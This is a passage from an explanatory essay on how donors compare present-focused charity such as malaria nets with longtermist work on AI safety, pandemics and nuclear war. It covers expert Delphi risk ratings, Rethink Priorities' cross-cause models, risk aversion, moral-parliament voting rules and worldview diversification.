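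If he is right, the consequences for longtermism are large, because only AI safety beat nets on all of Greaves and MacAskill's estimates of the number of future people. The best remaining option, strengthening health systems against pandemics, does slightly worse than nets on the most cautious estimate. A donor would then need to expect a much larger future population to prefer future-focused work on longtermist grounds.

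### What stands without later generations

Neither Shulman and Thornley's case for more government spending nor Jones's depends on the far future. A donor who counts only people alive today can also prefer AI safety to nets, but she has to accept something like the assumptions in the first row of the first table above: that the risk is several per cent, that it will arrive within a few decades, and that $1 billion would remove about 1% of it. If she thinks the risk is 0.1%, or that money would reduce it very little, she should buy nets unless later generations count.

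Leaving out later generations also changes which dangers deserve the most work. Derek Parfit asked readers to compare a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everybody. The second is only slightly worse for people alive now, but counting later generations makes it far worse if survivors of the first would have rebuilt civilisation and had descendants for millions of years. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when researchers also told them to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

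How much a donor cares about the far future can affect how much she gives to preventing nuclear war. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5%, but the chance of one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects at only 0.1%. A donor who thinks mainly of people alive now should take the 5% risk very seriously. One who thinks mainly of the far future will probably put more of her money into AI safety and preventing engineered pandemics, although a nuclear war could also leave the survivors more exposed to those dangers.

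Some projects make sense only if later generations count. The clearest example is a refuge where a few thousand people could survive a disaster and rebuild. It would save almost none of the people alive today, but it might save everyone who came after them. Preparing for threats more than a century away is another example.

A government that gave the far future overwhelming weight would go much further than ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends. It might pay scientists to stay out of risky fields, build colonies cut off from the rest of the world, and cut pensions and medical care to fund them. Shulman and Thornley think that voters would never accept this, and that it would reduce the risk of catastrophe only a little more than following cost-benefit analysis would, because the best measures would already be in place. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen escapes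 and a 10% chance that an escaped pathogen destroys civilisation, so the total risk is 1%. A measure that halves the first chance cuts the total risk by 0.5 percentage points. A second measure that halves the other chance then cuts it by only 0.25 points.

They would rather longtermists persuade their fellow citizens to pay for refuges voluntarily. If Americans were willing to contribute an average of $5 a year, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

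## How present and future risks are compared in practice

A donor who has decided how much later generations count still has to compare bed nets, refuges and AI research. Companies face a similar problem all the time. A chemical firm has to prevent spills this year and also prepare for limits on carbon emissions that could one day threaten its whole business, and its directors would treat both as real risks. After the open letters about AI in 2023, Henrik Sætra and John Danaher proposed that people arguing about AI should borrow the methods such firms use.

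### Putting every risk on one grid

Managers often start with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and impact on the other. In Sætra and Danaher's illustration, biased decisions by AI are extremely likely but do less damage, while extinction caused by runaway AI is unlikely but would have a very high impact. Managers then choose whether to tolerate each risk, reduce it, transfer it to someone else (for instance by buying insurance), or stop the activity that causes it. The effort should be in proportion to the risk, so a company might work hard on bias, take a few precautions against loss of control, and tolerate the remaining risk for now.

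Sætra and Danaher also separate evaluating a risk from the politics of discussing it. Someone might believe that AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction and still object that talk of extinction helps large companies shape the rules. Experiments on AI systems could change this estimate, but only evidence about lobbying could answer the objection. Sætra and Danaher don't expect everyone to accept this separation. Some critics think that choosing which risks to measure is already political, and others distrust the people who warn about extinction too much to fill in a matrix with them.

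A risk matrix is more useful for showing risks on one page than for ranking them. Suppose "very high" impact starts at a million deaths. A 1% chance of killing a million people means 10,000 expected deaths, and a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion means 80 million, but both risks go in the same square. Insurance is also useless against extinction, since nobody would be left to pay or receive a claim.

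### What 272 experts thought of 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports the results of a Delphi study, in which people answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers between rounds. The organisers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and collected their first ratings in September 2025. In October and November, the experts saw how everyone had answered and why, and could revise their ratings. About four fifths completed all three rounds.

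The 24 kinds of risk ranged from discrimination and loss of privacy to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. For each risk in their own area, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that the risk might cause over the next five years. "Substantial" harm meant up to 99 casualties or $100 million in losses, "severe" meant up to a million deaths or $10 billion, and "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion. Each level also had descriptions for harms without a price, such as damage to democracy. Experts did this once assuming that governments and companies would carry on as usual, and once assuming that they would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

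These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Average severity, 1–5 | Chance of catastrophe by late 2030 | With pragmatic efforts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities in AI systems | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
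| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The order within the table means little, because the severity scores are almost identical. The chances of catastrophe differ more, but each is uncertain by several percentage points in either direction. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. With pragmatic efforts, five stayed above 10%: the three shown in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 fell below 5%. We can't add these chances, because one disaster could count under several headings.

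Familiar and hypothetical harms are mixed near the top, so the answers don't support simply ranking present harms above future ones, or the reverse. But the scale gives some very different outcomes the same rating. At the $10 million per life that American policymakers use, a million deaths equal a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold for a catastrophe. An expert who expected a $150 billion wave of cybercrime and one who expected a pandemic could have given the same answer. Extinction also gets the same label as a million deaths, so the study can't help anyone decide how much extra weight extinction deserves.

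The percentages may be too high as well. The experts were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and they had no track record of accurate forecasting. Participants in forecasting tournaments have put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01–0.35%, though they were forecasting a much worse one, which kills around 800 million people.

### Why the biggest risk may not be the best one to work on

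The Delphi study ranks dangers, but a donor needs to compare the impact of work on each one. Suppose $10 million would lower one risk from 20% to 19.9% and another from 5% to 4.5%. If the two catastrophes would be equally bad, the money would do five times as much good if spent on the smaller risk.

In the last column of the table, the chance of catastrophe from competition between developers falls by almost ten points with pragmatic efforts, more than for power centralisation. This doesn't show that competition is the better problem to work on, because the researchers didn't ask which measures would work or how easily anyone could reduce each risk. They suggest three possible reasons for the larger falls: the risk may be easier to reduce, people may already be reducing it, or it may have been higher to begin with. If people are already reducing it, extra money may achieve little.

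They also left "pragmatic" vague on purpose, because a precise figure might have influenced the answers. One expert could have been imagining a new reporting rule and another an international treaty. Without knowing which measures the experts had in mind, nobody can use their answers to calculate the good done per dollar.

### Simulating the next $1,000

In 2023, Rethink Priorities released a model that compares global health, animal welfare and work against existential risk in a single unit, the disability-adjusted life-year (DALY), which is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. Users enter a range for each uncertain quantity, such as the cost of a campaign or the yearly risk of extinction. The model picks a random value from each range, calculates how many DALYs $1,000 would prevent, and repeats this 150,000 times. Each run also randomly determines whether the project succeeds,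 fails or backfires.

Work to reduce existential risk did the most good on average when the model included the distant future and used inputs that Rethink Priorities found plausible. But that average swung between positive and negative from one set of 150,000 runs to the next, and stabilized only after billions of runs.

Suppose a project has a one in a million chance of saving a billion lives, so its expected value is 1,000 lives. About 86% of the time, a simulation with 150,000 runs will produce no successes, and the project will look worthless. If there is exactly one success, the project will look nearly seven times better than it is. More runs can fix this, but a donor will see only one real outcome.

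### What risk aversion does to the ranking

Many people would rather save ten lives for certain than take a 2% chance of saving 1,000, although the gamble saves twice as many on average. In Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, Laura Duffy separated three attitudes that might lie behind such a choice:

- A donor may dislike spending money that does nothing or causes harm.
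- She may dislike unknown odds. Duffy represents this by giving extra weight to the more pessimistic estimates of what a project would do.
- She may want above all to avoid the worst states of the world, such as one in which humanity has lost its future or billions of farmed animals are suffering intensely.

The next table gives some of Duffy's results. A score of 3 means $1,000 does at least 1,000 units of good, a score of 4 means at least 10,000, and a negative score means the project is worse than doing nothing. The units differ between columns, so the scores are best compared within a column.

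| Project | No risk aversion | Dislikes waste and harm | Dislikes unknown odds | Avoids the worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existential risk, long-lasting effect, riskier | 5 | −5 | −5 | 4 |
| Existential risk, long-lasting effect, safer | 4 | −3 | 4 | 3 |
| Existential risk, shorter effect, riskier | 3 | −3 | −3 | 2 |
| Existential risk, shorter effect, safer | 2 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Campaigns to free hens from cages | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
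| Malaria nets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

"Long-lasting" means the benefit continues for roughly 10,000 to 100,000 years, and "shorter" means 100 to 1,000 years. The riskier projects have a larger expected effect, but they are less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire.

A donor who dislikes waste and harm should reject all four existential risk projects, even if she isn't very cautious. Someone neutral about risk would give up saving ten people for certain in exchange for any chance above 1% of saving 1,000. On Duffy's figures, someone who requires a 3% chance shouldn't fund any of these projects. If her caution follows a simple power curve, she treats a one-in-a-million chance as if it were about 1 in 76 million. But if she dislikes unknown odds instead, the safer long-lasting project is still the best in the table. A donor who prefers nets because she is risk-averse therefore needs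 to specify which kind of risk she dislikes.

Risk aversion can also change the ranking within a cause. In Duffy's model, lobbying for road safety laws in poor countries has about a 24% chance of success and roughly the same expected value as bed nets. A modest dislike of failure cuts the value of lobbying relative to nets by at least half.

The hen campaigns do better than nets in every column. This result depends on how much a hen's welfare matters. Duffy assumed that hens are about 90% likely to be sentient and, if so, have on average 0.29 times a human's capacity for welfare. If that capacity is instead 0.01 to 0.04 times a human's, the campaigns probably still beat nets, but by less than a factor of ten. The existential risk rows depend just as heavily on guesses, and Duffy warns that her results apply only to small donations because she left out diminishing returns.

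*How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving* argues that caution can also be a reason to divide a donation. Suppose two charities each have an independent 50% chance of success, and a successful charity would save ten lives with $200 or five with $100. Giving all $200 to one charity leaves a 50% chance of saving nobody. Splitting it equally reduces that chance to 25%, and the expected number of lives saved is still five.

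### Letting moral views vote

A donor may also be unsure which moral theory is right. *Rethink's CURVE Sequence*, an outside review of this research, describes how the ranking changes under contractualism, on which we must justify our actions to each person they affect and can't simply add up small benefits to many people. The most reliable global health work then ranks above work on existential risk, even if the existential risk work has a higher expected value.

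Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool* uses a parliament to represent uncertainty about moral beliefs and attitudes to risk. Each delegate holds one combination of these, called a worldview, and the delegates divide a budget among charities. The user decides how many seats each worldview gets.

She also has to choose how the delegates reach a decision, and this can matter more than how the seats are divided. In one trial with no diminishing returns, a rule that protects the least satisfied delegate gave all the money to global health. A rule that averages each charity's value across the worldviews gave it all to animals, while bargaining and approval voting divided it. Rethink Priorities' own team found the size of this effect striking. Because the rule matters so much, someone who tries several before picking one can get almost any answer she likes.

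In May 2026 Rethink Priorities (2026) began using a newer model to distribute real money. Donors pay into its Cross-Cause Fund, which divides their gifts among eight specialist funds for global health, farmed animals, AI safety, nuclear weapons and biological threats. The model scores each fund under every worldview, after dividing its effects into six periods:

score = sum over the six periods of (good done in the period × weight the worldview gives that period)

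The last period starts 500 years from now. Suppose a project does 10 units of good before then and a billion afterwards. The project scores 10 under a worldview that gives the last period no weight, and about a million under one that gives it a weight of 0.001. Rethink Priorities agrees that any weight meaningfully above zero makes projects against extinction score very highly. The fund uses 14 worldviews, some of which ignore the far future, so that its conclusions don't depend entirely on a single weight.

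The model then allocates an imaginary $200 million in steps of $2 million, lowering a fund's score each time it receives money. It does this separately under each voting rule and takes a weighted average of the results. The model launched with nine voting rules, and Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* now lists six. In the current version, a worldview can also include a discount for effects subject to cluelessness, which makes it possible to try something like bracketing. Another setting reduces the weight of the most optimistic 2.5% of simulations, a cut-off that Rethink Priorities acknowledges is a judgement call.

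A reader named Nick Laing worried that the researchers' sympathies could influence the many judgements in the model. He thought, going by the staff page, that half the team had been strong advocates for animals and none had a special interest in global health. Marcus Davis, who runs Rethink Priorities, replied that the people on that page weren't the main contributors and the project's leader had started out in global health research. He agreed that no organisation in effective altruism is unbiased on this question, and said that publishing the assumptions lets others find the mistakes.

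Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund our first distribution round* reported grants of more than $700,000. A reader asked in the comments where one estimate for cage-free campaigns came from. Duffy explained that she had combined an outside evaluator's range of 2 to 44 hens helped per dollar with a charity's own figure of 2. She multiplied the charity's figure by 6 to 15 because it hadn't counted the benefit of speeding up reforms, then cut the result by 70% as a rough allowance for diminishing returns. The combined estimate was about 10 hens per dollar. While checking, she noticed that the published upper limit should have been 29 instead of 22. She also confirmed that the available figures measured the average effect of past spending, whereas the model should use the effect of the next dollar.

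Campaigns for hens are among the easier things to measure in the model in Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund*. The paper reports less confidence in how it divides money among AI, nuclear and biological risks, because that depends on guesses about how much each adds to the risk of extinction.

### Giving each worldview its own budget

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has long divided its money without converting everything into one unit. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky used chickens to explain the difficulty. Some people think a chicken has essentially no moral significance compared with a human, while others think it matters at least 1–10% as much, and more research on farms won't settle the disagreement. If chickens do matter that much, work on factory farming could be far more cost-effective than work on global health, but if they have essentially no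 significance, the work has essentially no value.

Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* lists four worldviews that now guide its grants. One prioritises measurable gains in health and income, another preventing global catastrophes, and a third scientific progress, while the fourth extends concern to animals. Coefficient Giving divides large sums among them according to how credible it finds each, without a precise formula. It accepts that this won't maximise impact by any single standard.

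Coefficient Giving also gives a good argument against its own policy. An investor diversifies partly because she could go bankrupt, but a philanthropist's failed project doesn't ruin anyone, so she can put all her money into her best guess. Coefficient Giving replies that there may be no neutral scale for picking one worldview as the best guess, and that each worldview offers only a limited number of excellent opportunities. Working in several fields also makes it easier to move money if its views change. These reasons apply mostly to very large funders, and it thinks smaller donors can sensibly concentrate on one area.

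*Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen, 2024) describes a different approach that Open Philanthropy used within global health and wellbeing. It converted benefits such as longer lives and higher incomes into one unit, then funded the best areas, moving money to wherever another dollar would do more good until it would do equal good in each.

Budgets that stay fixed from year to year can waste good opportunities, as Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, points out. Suppose a foundation gives malaria and AI safety the same amounts every year, and another $1 million would achieve the following (in invented numbers):

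| | Malaria | AI safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This year | 250 lives | 2 units of risk reduction |
| Next year | 150 lives | 4 units of risk reduction |

If the foundation moves $1 million from AI safety to malaria this year and moves it back next year, it saves 100 more lives and reduces the risk by 2 more units, at no extra cost. By keeping the budgets fixed, it acts as if a unit of risk reduction were worth at least 125 lives this year and at most 37.5 lives next year.

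The worldviews could trade with each other to avoid this. Sempere considers that a patch, because the exchange rate would depend on how well each side bargains. He would prefer that the foundation directly estimate how much it values each kind of good, though he concedes that such estimates are still very rudimentary for speculative longtermist work. One reply is that a person torn between two moral views may have no exchange rate to discover. Even then, missing the trade in the table is a mistake, because that trade would leave both views better off by their own standards.

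Sempere says that Open Philanthropy's actual scheme is probably more sophisticated than the one he criticises. In 2017, Open Philanthropy described an "outlier opportunities" principle, under which it would give up a modest amount of good as judged by one worldview to do an unusually large amount as judged by another. This would allow the biggest trades between worldviews but miss many smaller ones. A foundation also has to predict next year's opportunities or hold back some money until it sees them.

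### A simple rule for splitting the money

A donor willing to say how much each kind of work is worth can calculate a split. Let *x* be everything that people spend on present-focused work and *y* everything they spend on future-focused work. If returns on both are logarithmic, the total value is:

value = *a* log *x* + *b* log *y*

The weight *a* stands for how much good a doubling of present-focused work would do, and *b* for how much a doubling of future-focused work would do. (Each weight is the problem's scale multiplied by its tractability.) Another dollar of present-focused work adds *a* ÷ *x*, and another dollar of future-focused work adds *b* ÷ *y*. If one of these is larger, moving a dollar towards it does more good, so the best split makes them equal:

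*a* ÷ *x* = *b* ÷ *y*, and therefore *x* ÷ *y* = *a* ÷ *b*

Everyone's combined spending should be divided in the ratio *a* to *b*, so a donor who divides her own giving this way will usually get it wrong. Suppose she thinks *a* is three times *b*, and others already spend $90 million on present-focused work and $9 million on future-focused work. A 3 to 1 split would require $30 million for future-focused work, so she should give her whole $10,000 to it, even though she thinks doubling present-focused work is worth three times as much as doubling future-focused work.

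A foundation with $50 million is large enough to close the gap, so it would have to divide its money. It would give $21.75 million to present-focused work and $28.25 million to future-focused work, bringing the totals to $111.75 million and $37.25 million.

The same ratio can come from bargaining between worldviews. Suppose each worldview places value only on its own kind of work, and the donor chooses the split that maximises *x* to the power *a* times *y* to the power *b*, where *a* and *b* are now the donor's confidence in each worldview. This is a simple case of Nash bargaining, one of the methods in Rethink Priorities' model. A donor with 60% confidence in one worldview and 40% in the other then gets a 60 to 40 split, without having to say how many lives a unit of risk reduction is worth.

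The rule is easy to misuse because *y* has to include later spending, as in Cotton-Barratt's argument. If the $9 million in the example will grow to a total of $60 million in time to help, future-focused work is already set to get more than its share, and the small donor should buy nets.

The best split also depends on how quickly returns diminish. If value rises with the square root of spending instead of its logarithm, the best ratio becomes (*a* ÷ *b*)², so a donor who thinks *a* is three times *b* should split the money 9 to 1. If returns don't diminish at all, all the money should go to whichever side does more good per dollar.

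The weights are an even bigger problem. Greaves and MacAskill's main and pessimistic estimates for AI safety differ by a factor of 100,000, even when both assume the same number of future people. If *b* is that uncertain, the right share for future-focused work could be almost everything or almost nothing.

### Steps in a sound comparison

A donor who wants to make the comparison herself could go through these steps in order. Each can fail in its own way.

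1. **List specific projects.** Nobody can donate to "the future", and projects within a cause differ enormously. The list will favour work that somebody has already measured. Rethink Priorities' fund doesn't yet cover climate change, for example, and says that its omissions aren't judgements about quality.
2. **Estimate what the next dollar would change, including the chance that it does harm.** If no estimate exists, the donor can work backwards to the effect that would match nets, such as a cut in the risk of extinction of 1 in 4 million for $10 million. This helps only if she has some way to judge whether the project could achieve it.
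3. **Convert the benefits into one unit and write down the rate.** Someone who thinks no such rate exists can still look for trades like the one in Sempere's argument.
4. **Choose how to treat risk, the far future and moral disagreement before seeing the ranking.** There is no agreed way to do this, but choosing first makes it harder to pick whichever rule favours nets, or AI, after the fact.
5. **Vary the doubtful inputs and note which ones reverse the answer.** Varying them one at a time can miss combinations. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 model, work against existential risk could become hugely harmful in expectation if the projects most likely to backfire did so in the futures where humanity spreads fastest through space.
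6. **Add up what others are spending and will spend.** They may react to the donor's gift. A grant can attract another funder to a neglected field, or persuade one to leave because the work now has enough money, and there is little data on which will happen.
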